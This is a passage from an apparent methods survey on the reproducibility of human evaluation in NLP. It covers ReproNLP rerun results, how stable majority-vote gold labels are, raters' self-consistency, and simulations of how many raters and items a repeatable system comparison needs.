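Some pairs of laboratories reached opposite conclusions from the same instructions. Atanasova and colleagues (2020) had three raters rank three explanations of a fact-checking verdict by how well they covered the important points. The human-written explanation came first. Loakman and Lin (2024) reran the study in *ReproHum #0087-01* and found the same order for all three explanations. In a second rerun, at Peking University, the human-written explanation came last, with an average rank of 2.18 instead of 1.48. The original figures are also in doubt, because neither laboratory could calculate the published averages from the raw ratings.

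Two reruns of a meeting-summary evaluation by Feng and colleagues (2021) also disagreed. Panels of four raters scored the human-written summaries 4.70 out of 5 for informativeness in the original study, 4.60 in one rerun and 2.40 in the other. One rerun matched the original order for 18 of the 21 pairs, and the other matched it for 12, barely more than expected by chance.

An evaluation with many raters can also fail to repeat. Puduppully and Lapata (2021) had more than 200 people rate texts about basketball games, each generated from a table of statistics. A simple template-filling program came last for grammaticality, coherence and conciseness in the original study and in one rerun, but first on all three in the other rerun. Its grammaticality score was −61.7 in the original, −23.3 in one rerun and +17.1 in the other. Neither the laboratory that found the reversal nor the organisers could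 explain it.

The 2024 and 2025 ReproNLP reports contain 22 reruns by partner laboratories. In 11 of them, every pair of systems kept its original order. Across all the reruns, 116 of 154 pairs (75%) kept their order, compared with about half expected by chance. Published rankings are therefore informative, but a reader who relies on a single comparison between two systems has a substantial risk of being misled.

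Belz and Thomson pointed out in 2024 that when two reruns with the same design give different results, the design cannot explain the difference. The cause must be the raters each laboratory happened to recruit, how it carried out the work, or chance. If the same design can give a CV* of 5 or 26, a difference of that size between two designs may have nothing to do with the designs.

### Which designs did better

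In 2025, Belz and colleagues nevertheless looked for patterns in the mean CV* of 26 rated criteria from the three years of reruns. By their own thresholds, reproducibility was good for 8 criteria, medium for 13 and poor for 5. They concluded that evaluations with more raters and few response options tended to reproduce better, and that relative judgements, where raters compare systems, seemed to reproduce better than direct ratings. Two counting tasks had the worst reproducibility. The table groups the 26 values by these features.

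| Feature | Criteria | Median CV* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or more raters | 14 | 13.2 | 1.1–84.8 |
| Six or fewer raters | 11 | 28.2 | 2.8–149.7 |
| Two or three response options | 17 | 15.7 | 1.1–58.7 |
| More options, or a count | 9 | 26.9 | 3.4–149.7 |
| Relative judgement | 11 | 20.5 | 1.1–33.9 |
| Direct rating | 10 | 18.2 | 2.8–58.7 |
| Count | 3 | 84.8 | 11.9–149.7 |

The rows on panel size leave out one criterion, which four raters judged in the original study and 35 judged in a rerun. The last three rows leave out two criteria on which raters sorted texts into plausible and implausible. The values also mix comparisons of two runs with comparisons of three, and the organisers warn that the two kinds are not directly comparable.

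The number of raters has the best support as an explanation. With seven or more, CV* was below 23 in 13 of 14 cases. With six or fewer, it was above 25 in 8 of 11, and the three exceptions all come from one study of dialogue summaries. Rankings, which do not depend on where scores lie on the scale, show the same pattern. In the 22 reruns from 2024 and 2025, larger panels kept 54 of 62 pairs in order (87%), while smaller panels kept 62 of 92 (67%). The effect is also easy to explain, since one unusually strict rater affects a panel of two much more than a panel of 120.

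The advantage of relative judgements is weaker than it looks. Belz and colleagues compared average CV*, which was 16.35 for relative judgements and 23.06 for direct ratings. Two very poor results pull up the average for direct ratings, and the medians slightly favour direct ratings. Relative judgements also tended to have large panels. Nine of the eleven had seven or more raters, and the two with small panels, Atanasova's and Gu's, had a CV* of 28.2 and 33.9. Two direct ratings with at least 40 raters had a CV* of 3.4 and 10.5. Comparing systems may still protect an evaluation from changes in how strict raters are, but these reruns do not show that it does more than a large panel would.

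To support using few response options, the organisers say that seven of the eight criteria with a CV* under 11 had three or fewer. Their table actually shows nine criteria under 11. Of all 26 criteria, 17 had three or fewer options, so we would expect about six of the nine to have that few by chance. Three of the seven also come from the same dialogue study. Few options may help, but this is almost no evidence that they do.

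Counts were hard to reproduce mainly when the things being counted were rare. In a second experiment by Puduppully and Lapata, raters used one form to count the facts in a text that the statistics supported and the facts that they contradicted. Supported facts averaged about four to seven per text, and their count varied much less between runs (CV* of 11.88) than the count of contradicted facts (CV* of 84.78). For the human-written texts, the average number of contradicted facts was 0.07 in the original experiment and 1.53 and 0.66 in the reruns. The same people did both counts, so counting itself cannot be the problem. Belz and Thomson suggested in 2023 that the count of contradicted facts was less stable because such facts were rare, and noted that people find it hard to agree on what counts as a numerical fact.

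The worst result, 149.72, comes from a study in which Kasner and Dušek (2022) counted repetitions in their own systems' outputs. They found none for three of the six systems. When one of two scores is zero, CV* is 199.4 whatever the other is, so for these systems a rerun that found a single repetition would have produced the same CV* as the actual rerun, which found 9 to 13. The same two systems had the most repetitions in both studies, with 79 and 41 in the original and 156 and 84 in the rerun, and 11 of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order. The new raters were clearly counting differently, but the developers would have reached much the same conclusions about which systems to fix.

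One value in the table depends on an unconfirmed assumption. In the synthetic speech test, the first rerun's results did not correlate with the original's until the laboratory swapped the labels of the two speech systems, which raised the correlation to 0.99. The organisers thought the audio files had probably been mixed up but could not confirm it. In the summary, they used the CV* after the swap, 14.55. Without the swap it is 41.08, which would be a second clear exception among the large panels.

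Other results are missing from the table, including the better of the two readability reruns, which had a CV* of 4.79. The table also leaves out a criterion that Belz uses as an example, overall quality in a study of reactions to news headlines. The order of three systems on that criterion was completely reversed in the rerun, with a mean CV* of 44.83. The table does include social acceptability from the same rerun, at 10.46.

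The 26 criteria come from only 18 papers, whose authors could all supply their materials and whose evaluations didn't require expensive or highly specialised raters. The organisers also examined several features of each design after seeing the results, so some were likely to appear to matter by chance. ReproHum's balanced selection of experiments was meant to allow a proper test, but some second reruns were still missing in 2025. The project's funding ended in May 2024, and Belz and colleagues expected the 2025 edition of ReproNLP to be the last.

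The papers date from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots became widely used. Many compared systems that differed greatly in quality, which makes a ranking easier to reproduce. Hosking and Lapata's best and worst programs were almost 100 points apart on a 200-point scale. Gu's two summarisers, whose order changed in one rerun, were less than a fifth of their scale apart. Comparisons between today's leading chatbots, such as the HPV study's 4.37 against 4.12 for accuracy, are usually closer to Gu's case. Unless these comparisons use much larger panels, their rankings may well be less reproducible than the 75% figure suggests.

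## Collecting the same labels twice

The ReproNLP laboratories collected new ratings of each system's outputs, but many benchmarks use raters only once, to label a fixed set of items such as film reviews or online comments. Researchers pay several people to label each item and keep the most common answer as the gold label. A program can then score any new system by comparing its answers with the gold labels. In *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, Pandita and Homan (2026) write that the habit of collecting only three to five labels per item comes from research on machine learning in general, not on evaluation.

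If a second collection would produce a different gold label, every score computed from that label is unstable too. Suppose system A gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no items right and system B gets 78. If the label flips on one item that A got right and B got wrong, both systems have 79. If they had given the same answer to that item, their scores would have moved together and A would still lead by two. Unstable labels therefore matter most to a close comparison on the items that the systems answer differently.

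### The votes behind a label

Two comments may both have the gold label "toxic", one by a vote of five to none and the other by three to two. They look the same in a dataset that contains only gold labels, but the second label is much more likely to flip if five new people vote.

How much more likely a reversal is depends on how the whole population of raters would vote, and five votes give only a rough estimate of that. If the population splits exactly as the sample did, 60% of raters would call the second comment toxic, and a new panel of five would reverse the label 32% of the time. The same assumption implies that the unanimous label would never flip, which is too optimistic because five people can agree by chance. The last column of the table instead assumes that, before any votes are collected, every possible split of the population is equally likely.

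| First vote | Chance of a flip if the population splits the same way | Chance of a flip if every split was equally likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0% | 6% |
| 4 to 1 | 6% | 20% |
| 3 to 2 | 32% | 39% |

Narrow votes are common. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of automatic evaluators for AI agents, three raters judged 150 pairs. They were unanimous on 77 and split two to one on the other 73. If the wider population of raters also splits two to one on those 73 pairs, three new raters would reverse about 19 of the 73 labels.

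If a single vote decides even one item, majority-vote rankings of closely matched systems cannot be perfectly stable across random subsets of the raters. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) argue in *STABLEVAL* that this holds for systems in general, but their proof sketch assumes small gaps, and one flipped item cannot reorder two systems that are 20 points apart.

### Nine test sets labelled again

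In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues used software to find items in ten well-known test sets whose labels were probably wrong. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then checked each item, choosing the original label, the software's suggested label, both or neither. The team counted the original label as correct if at least three workers chose it.

In *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* (2022), Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker repeated this check for nine of the ten test sets, again with five workers per item. They reduced each answer to whether the worker chose the benchmark's label, then compared the new majority votes with the original ones. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of interchangeable raters. The table gives alpha between individual raters in the original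 study, between the original and new majority votes, and between two sets of majority votes from better-qualified workers.

| Test set | Material | Items | Individual raters | Majority votes | Majority votes, better-qualified raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | −0.005 | 0.075 | 0.306 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.074 | 0.644 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 0.144 | 0.071 | 0.379 |
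| CIFAR-10 | Tiny images | 275 | 0.178 | 0.384 | 0.457 |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 0.245 | 0.387 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny images | 2,235 | 0.290 | 0.428 | 0.777 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 0.377 | 0.526 | 0.578 |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 400 | 0.423 | 0.582 | 0.756 |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 0.474 | 0.435 | 0.444 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that the majority votes in the three text sets had zero reliability. Raw agreement alone would not have shown this, because the two majorities on 20news matched for 76.3% of items, and chance would give 74.2%. "Zero" is a slight overstatement for Amazon and IMDB, which have so many items that a simple chi-square test would put both just above chance (p-values of about 0.02 and 0.01). The difference matters little in practice, since the two IMDB majorities matched for 59.0% of reviews, compared with 55.9% expected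 by chance.

The raters in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* saw only items that software had already flagged as suspicious, such as 100 of the 10,000 digits in MNIST's test set. The full paper makes this clear, but the conference's abstract describes the material as nine highly cited evaluation datasets. The flagged items are probably among the hardest to label, so the results are weak evidence about the benchmarks as a whole. The results do show a problem with correcting a benchmark by majority vote, because a second team following the same procedure would correct a different set of items.

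Workers in the original study saw example images or texts for some tasks. Those examples were not public, so workers in the rerun saw none. Agreement between individual raters on ImageNet fell from 0.474 to 0.224, and the missing examples may be one reason.

For the last column, the team hired workers with Amazon's "masters" qualification and experience of at least 100,000 tasks. Two panels of five labelled about 100 items from each test set. Reliability rose in all nine and passed 0.6, a common minimum, in four. The improvements for ImageNet, MNIST and CIFAR-10 are too small to mean much with so few items, but the jump for Amazon reviews is far too big to be noise. Some of that jump may not be due to the workers' qualifications, because the earlier figures compare panels hired by two different teams about a year apart, whereas the same team hired both of the better-qualified panels.

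### When voting helps

Majority voting cancels out individual mistakes only if raters lean towards different answers for different items. When agreement is no better than chance, they lean the same way on every item. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of voting "correct" on any item. Two panels of five will each call an item correct 68% of the time, and their majorities will match on 57% of items. That is the rate expected by chance, so alpha will be zero. With 101 raters per item, each panel would call almost every item correct, and the two would match on about 96% of items. Alpha would still be zero, because the votes contain no information about which labels are wrong.

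The overall share of labels that raters confirm can be stable even when individual labels change. Wong and colleagues found no significant shift in that share between the two collections. A stable share is enough to estimate a benchmark's error rate, but not to measure a system's accuracy, which depends on which labels are right.

Where raters do share some signal, combining them works well. In Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, two of the same researchers twice collected 13 ratings of how similar in meaning two words were, for each of 353 pairs. The reliability of a single rating was 0.574, but that of an average of 13 was 0.940. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts almost the same figure:

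reliability of an average of K ratings = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rating. The result is 0.946 when r = 0.574 and K = 13, and zero for any K when r = 0. The formula applies to averages, and Wong and colleagues knew of no equivalent for majority votes.

It also assumes that both panels come from the same pool and understand the task in the same way. That may not have been true of the better-qualified raters of IMDB reviews. Agreement between individual raters was 0.495, but agreement between the two panels' majority votes was only 0.379, even though combining five votes should have made the results more consistent. One possible explanation is that the raters within each panel understood the task in a similar way, but the two panels understood it differently.

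### Error or opinion

Wong and colleagues see disagreement mainly as a sign of poor data collection, which better raters and better-designed tasks would fix. Others think that treating disagreement as error throws away information. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that people may disagree because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers, and that datasets should keep this variation. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) advocate the same approach, which they call perspectivism. In practice, it means publishing every rater's label, or the share of raters who chose each label, instead of a single gold label.

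The best evidence that instructions can remove disagreement comes from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

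| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking about criteria instead of feelings made no difference on its own, so the improvement must come from the detailed guidelines. The second group agreed because its members applied a written rule in place of their own views, so the first group's disagreement is not necessarily an error. A company enforcing a content policy needs the second group's labels, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs the first group's. Röttger and colleagues call the second group's approach prescriptive and the first's descriptive, and advise dataset creators to choose one. They did not test whether another 20 people with the same guidelines would produce the same labels.

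Some disagreement is plainly error. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, alpha rose from 0.100 to 0.412 during training as the researchers refined their guidelines over four sets of texts. The raters were also gaining practice, which may explain part of the rise. One rater's work tended to get worse towards the end of a set, which the researchers attributed to lapses of attention or overload, and they left this rater out of the final round.

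The most persuasive evidence on the other side is that disagreement often depends on who the raters are. Studies cited by Röttger and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely than others to call random social media comments toxic, and that non-Black raters were more likely to call African American English toxic. Careless mistakes would not correlate with age or identity. The second finding could still be a shared mistake, if raters misread a dialect they don't speak.

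Raters can also disagree when each seems sure of the answer. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) relabelled items from a benchmark in which raters judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Raters could choose several labels if they were unsure, but chose only one in 83% of responses. They still disagreed with each other, even on items where the original raters had been unanimous, although the study was designed to include only 12 such items.

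When raters disagree, the labels alone often can't show who is right. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters all gave the same answer on 62% of texts. In the next round, a newcomer replaced one of them, and three-way agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have misunderstood the task or had a lower threshold for what counts as stigma. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 researchers. They distinguish five sources of such problems: error, ambiguity, impossible tasks, subjectivity and the rater's identity. They point out that problems which look alike in the labels may need different remedies.

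The two approaches also set different standards for a rerun. With prescriptive labels, a new panel using the same guidelines should reproduce nearly every gold label, and if it doesn't, the guidelines or the raters are at fault. With descriptive labels, a rerun should reproduce the share of people who chose each label, but only if the new raters come from a similar population. Five votes are too few to estimate that share. If 60% of a population would call a comment toxic, the share in a panel of five typically differs from 60% by about 20 percentage points. One descriptive study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 raters, but they labelled only 15 texts.

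Bonagiri and colleagues propose an intermediate method that estimates how strict and how reliable each rater is, then gives a system partial credit for an answer that is only probably correct. One changed vote therefore shifts the score slightly instead of flipping a label. The method still assumes that each answer has one true level of quality, which a perspectivist would dispute. The paper also defines stability by leaving out some of the existing raters, which is a weaker test than recruiting new ones.

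### Rewording the guidelines

If raters are sensitive to the exact wording of their instructions, even a careful rerun may produce different labels. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Ten experienced freelancers rated 650 items, made up of chatbot replies and answers to questions, under several paraphrases of the same instructions. Their ratings matched 78% of the time on average. People seem fairly consistent across paraphrases, but the study does not report how often ratings would have matched under a single wording, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the rewording.

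Substantive changes to the instructions matter more. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) compared the words that crowd workers marked as important in texts under several versions of the instructions. Workers who had seen example annotations marked quite different words from those who had not. The hate speech experiment also supports this, since the detailed guidelines settled cases that a short definition left open. A laboratory that has lost the original instructions can probably replace a sentence safely, but not a set of examples or rules for difficult cases.

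### Raters who disagree with themselves

Asking a rater to label the same item again can help separate opinion from error. A rater who holds an unusual but settled view should give the same label twice, while a careless or undecided one often won't. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found that NLP papers rarely report how consistent raters are with themselves, and they recommend measuring it alongside agreement between raters.

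On tasks with firm rules, people can be almost perfectly consistent. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) compares grammar labels that its author gave to recurring phrases in medieval Latin documents, weeks or months apart. The labels agreed on at least 99% of 286 decisions, though the paper notes that exact repeats are the easiest case. Some human judgements of language model responses are stable too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale and gave similar scores when the same pairs came back much later in reverse order.

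Judgements that need more interpretation are less stable. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), raters looked for attempts at social influence in texts, and labelled some of the texts both before and after the main round. Experts agreed with their own earlier labels at an alpha of 0.514, and non-experts at 0.394. Agreement between different people was about 0.39 among experts and 0.29 among non-experts. Since alpha compares disagreement with the amount expected by chance, raters disagreed with their own earlier labels roughly 80% to 85% as much as they disagreed with each other. Some of the change in their own labels may be due to learning, because the raters had gained experience in between.

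*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports an extreme case. Three times, at intervals of between five weeks and ten months, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions, even though the expert had designed the labelling scheme. The same function often reappeared one step earlier or later. The study had a single reader and an unusual task, and the scheme had names for the functions but no definitions.

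Labels can change between rounds without getting worse. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored how subjective texts were and later rescored 250 of them. Their second-round scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either rater's scores correlated with their own first-round scores. The raters had at first disagreed widely on many of the 250 texts, so chance alone would bring some of their scores closer together. They may also have come to share a clearer idea of subjectivity, in which case the second set of labels is better even though it doesn't reproduce the first.

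## How many raters and items a repeatable comparison needs

A team worried that a second panel's labels could differ from the first panel's can collect more ratings, but it also has to decide how to divide them between items and raters. If it can pay for 2,500 ratings, it could have five people rate each of 500 items, or 50 people rate each of 50 items. The total is the number of items (N) times the number of ratings per item (K), so on a fixed budget, raising one means lowering the other.

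Common designs often collect too few ratings, however a team divides them between raters and items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated the most common design at EMNLP 2019, in which three workers rated each of 100 items. With typical amounts of disagreement, this design had too little power to reliably detect differences between two systems smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than three times ChatGPT's lead in accuracy in the HPV study.

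The most detailed advice on dividing a budget comes from Christopher Homan and Deepak Pandita of the Rochester Institute of Technology and Flip Korn and Chris Welty of Google Research. They use simulations because very few datasets have both many items and many ratings per item.

### How the simulation works

Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, built the original simulator, which produced numerical ratings. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended it to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". One simulated comparison runs as follows:

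1. For each item, the simulator draws the share of people who would choose each label. For one comment, 70% might choose "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". The researchers fit the spread of these shares to a real dataset.
2. It draws K human ratings of the item from those shares.
3. It draws K answers by model A from the same shares, so A answers just as a randomly chosen rater would.
4. It mixes noise into the shares for model B. B's share for each label is (1 − ε) × the human share + ε × a randomly drawn share, where ε sets the size of the disturbance.
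5. It scores both models against the human ratings and records the difference.
6. It pools the two models' answers, deals them out again at random, and records the difference between these two shuffled models.

After many repetitions, the p-value is the proportion of shuffled differences at least as large as the difference between A and B. Model A really is better, so with enough ratings the p-value should approach zero. The team tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and values of K from 1 to 500, and looked for the smallest budget that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less.

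The shares came from four datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 social media comments | 17,280, five per comment | Is it toxic? |
| DICES | 350 chatbot conversations | 123, who all rated every conversation | Is it safe? |
| D3code | 4,554 texts | 4,309, from 21 countries | Is it offensive? |
| Jobs | 2,000 tweets about work | five per tweet | Whose point of view is it (Q1)? Does it describe a change of job (Q3)? |

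### Accuracy and total variation

Accuracy treats the most common human rating of an item as its gold label and the most common of the model's K answers as the model's answer:

accuracy = (number of items on which the two match) / N

Total variation compares the full spread of answers instead, and a lower value is better:

total variation = (1/N) × Σ over items Σ over labels |model's share − human share|

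Textbooks usually halve this sum. Without the halving, it runs from 0 to 2.

Suppose six out of ten people call a comment toxic. Model A calls it toxic in seven of its ten answers and model B in all ten. Both models are right by the accuracy measure, because "toxic" is the most common label among the people and in each model's answers. On total variation, A scores |0.7 − 0.6| + |0.3 − 0.4| = 0.2, while B scores 0.8. A perspectivist would prefer A because its answers reflect the division among people, but a developer who wants a model to give the majority's answer has no reason to.

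The choice of measure also changes how many ratings a comparison needs. For ε = 0.3, the table lists the smallest sufficient budget and the K with the lowest p-value at that budget.

| Dataset | Possible labels | Ratings needed, accuracy | Best K | Ratings needed, total variation | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
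| Jobs Q1 | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs Q3 | 12 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, usually with K above 10. *Forest vs Tree* also tested two other measures that use the full spread of answers, and one of them, KL divergence, never needed more than 1,000 ratings.

When models were compared on accuracy, adding items was mostly better than adding raters per item, because majority voting hides B's noise. For the comment that 70% of people call toxic, B answers "toxic" 64% of the time if ε is 0.3 and its noise is split evenly between the two labels. With one human rating and one answer from each model, A matches the human with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58.0%, and B with probability 55.6%. With hundreds of each, "toxic" wins every vote and both models are always right, so their accuracy is the same. They still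 differ on total variation, where A's score approaches 0 and B's approaches 0.12.

The case for adding items rather than raters per item weakens as the number of possible labels grows, because one vote is a poor guide to which of twelve answers is most common. In simulations of invented datasets with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 12 labels, the best number of raters per item (K) for accuracy was 1, 2, 4, 10 and 80, respectively.

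The table also shows how much using more raters per item reduces the total number of ratings needed. When K is 1, total variation is 0 for a match and 2 for a mismatch, so it contains the same information as accuracy. Comparing by total variation on Toxicity would therefore take 2,500 ratings with one rating per comment. Raising K to 120 cuts that to 1,000, a worthwhile reduction, but those ratings cover only eight comments. The best designs for total variation use six to eight items on the first four datasets and a single item on Jobs Q3.

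Eight items are too few to compare two real models. Such designs work in the simulation because B is a noisier version of A on every item, so almost any item can reveal the difference. Real models tend to be weak only on particular items. In the HPV study, for example, all of DeepSeek's potentially harmful answers came from three of the 15 questions. If one question in five exposes a model's weakness, a set of eight will include no such question about 17% of the time.

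A team that wants to measure the size of a difference, not just detect one, would also choose a lower K. At the same budgets, confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with K between 5 and 8 on four of the five questions, and with K at 1 on Jobs Q3.

### How large a difference 1,000 ratings can detect

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for practitioners, says that about 1,000 ratings can give highly reproducible results and that teams often need more than ten raters per item. It doesn't say how small a difference 1,000 ratings can detect. The 1,000 figure comes from simulations with ε at 0.3, in which nearly a third of B's answers are noise. Developers often need to detect much smaller differences.

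In the same group's other 2026 paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues simulated numerical ratings based on seven datasets, including Toxicity. Here B's average answer to each item moves up or down by a random amount of at most ε, so the values of ε aren't comparable with those in *Forest vs Tree*. One measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the mean of a model's K answers and the mean of the K human ratings. On Toxicity, the number of ratings required for a significant difference in this error rose from 500 when ε was 0.2 to 2,000 when it was 0.1 and 10,000 when it was 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the requirement ranged across datasets from 2,000 ratings for Toxicity to 100,000 for a set of tweets about Brexit.

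Homan and colleagues conclude that even 5 to 10 responses per item, from each model and from the human raters, are not enough for many common measures. They add that a test set of 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, to show a significant difference in mean absolute error. The claim that 1,000 ratings can suffice assumes different measures, data and disturbances, so the two figures don't really conflict. A team can't take either figure as a general requirement and first has to decide what difference would matter to it.

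The paper's advice about "wins", the share of items on which A comes closer than B to the human average, is less well supported. It recommends more items and fewer responses per item, but in its own results with ε at 0.1, the best number of responses per item (K) was 100, the highest value in those results, on six of the seven datasets.

The standard for a "sufficient" budget in these simulations is also modest. Homan and colleagues count a budget as sufficient if the p-value, averaged over thousands of simulated comparisons, is below 0.05. If the measured differences follow a bell curve with the same spread whether or not the models differ, a single study with a budget that only just meets this standard would miss a real difference about one time in four.

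### Raters who judge many items

Both simulators treat every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, one person usually rates dozens or hundreds of items and brings the same habits to all of them. If a panel of five includes one unusually strict rater, that person's strictness affects the whole test set, and adding items doesn't reduce that effect.

In their May 2026 paper, Pandita and colleagues measured the effect of these habits. They dropped the fitted distributions and drew ratings directly from the real datasets, with replacement, so that the same rating could come up more than once. They did this in three ways:

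- **Whole panel.** They drew items, then drew K raters and used those same people's ratings on every item. This requires a dataset like DICES, in which everyone rated everything.
- **Item by item.** They drew items, then drew K raters separately for each one from the people who had rated it. A strict rater might appear on one item and not on the next, so personal habits largely average out.
- **By batch.** In Toxicity, the same people had rated each batch of 20 comments. The team drew batches, then comments within each batch, then K raters for the whole batch.

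The whole-panel and batch methods track raters across items, while the item-by-item method does not. In all three, responses from a second draw of raters serve as model A's answers. Model B's answers come from a similar draw, with a fraction ε of them changed at random.

Ignoring raters' habits made the evidence look stronger than it was when the metric was accuracy. On DICES, with 5,000 ratings and ε at 0.3, the p-value was 0.019 without tracking those habits and 0.045 with tracking. With ε at 0.2, 25,000 ratings were enough without tracking, but even 50,000 were not enough with it. On Toxicity, tracking raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 ratings to 2,500.

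That fivefold increase is rough because the team tested only a few budgets. The true requirement could be between 250 and 500 ratings without tracking and between 1,000 and 2,500 with it, so the ratio could be from 2 to 10. Some of the increase may also come from how the simulation produces the models' answers. With tracking, model A's answers come from a few people who each rate many items, unlike a real model's answers, and those people's habits make A's score vary more.

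Tracking also raised the best K for some measures. For the average error across labels, the best K rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity. For accuracy on Toxicity, it stayed at 1.

The May paper's results are also a check on *Forest vs Tree*, because both papers used the Toxicity, DICES and D3code datasets with ε = 0.3. The table gives the number of ratings needed for accuracy, with the best K in brackets.

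| Dataset | Fitted distributions | Real ratings, no tracking | Real ratings, tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 10,000 (100) | not tested |

Even without tracking, the requirement is five times lower on one dataset and four or five times higher on the other two. The advice to favour items over raters when measuring accuracy holds only for Toxicity. On DICES, the best K rises from 1 to 40, and on D3code from 2 to 100. The two papers add noise to B in slightly different ways, which may explain some of the difference. The best design for accuracy depends on simulation details that a team planning a real evaluation has no way to choose between.

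The low figure for Toxicity without tracking may be an artefact. Each comment has only five ratings, so when K is 1, there is a one in five chance that model A's "answer" is the same rating that serves as the human label. No real model has this advantage. Drawing 40 ratings from a pool of five also cannot show what 40 different people would say. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those for Toxicity, which also suggests that the small pool affects the results.

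### The variance formula

A formula from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, explains why a panel's habits matter so much. Stanford AIMS Lab gives it for designs in which every rater judges every item. Suppose raters score answers from two systems, and the researchers calculate how much higher each rater scored system A than system B on each item. The variance of the average difference is:

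variance = a/N + r/K + e/(N × K)

Here *a* measures how much A's lead varies from item to item, *r* measures how much it varies from rater to rater, and *e* measures the remaining variation. Raters contribute to *r* when some care more than others about whatever A does well. Being equally strict with both systems doesn't affect *r*, because the strictness cancels out.

An invented example uses a five-point scale, with a = 0.64, r = 0.09 and e = 1, and a budget of 2,500 ratings per system. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is the typical distance between the measured lead and the true one.

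| Items (N) | Raters (K) | a/N | r/K | e/(NK) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.0013 | 0.0180 | 0.0004 | 0.140 |
| 125 | 20 | 0.0051 | 0.0045 | 0.0004 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0128 | 0.0018 | 0.0004 | 0.122 |

With five raters, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of raters. Even with unlimited items, the standard error would fall only to 0.134. With 50 raters, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of items. The best division of this budget is close to the middle row, at about 133 items and 19 raters.

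A researcher who leaves out the rater term in the first row gets a standard error of 0.041 instead of 0.140. A measured lead of 0.15 would then look conclusive, at 3.7 standard errors from zero instead of 1.1. Researchers often make this mistake by averaging the raters' scores for each item and then running a significance test over the items. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) argued for including rater effects in the analysis of summary evaluations, using models that estimate them alongside the differences between systems.

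If every rater rates every item, halving the standard error from 0.100 to 0.050 would take about four times as many items and four times as many raters, and therefore about 16 times as many ratings.

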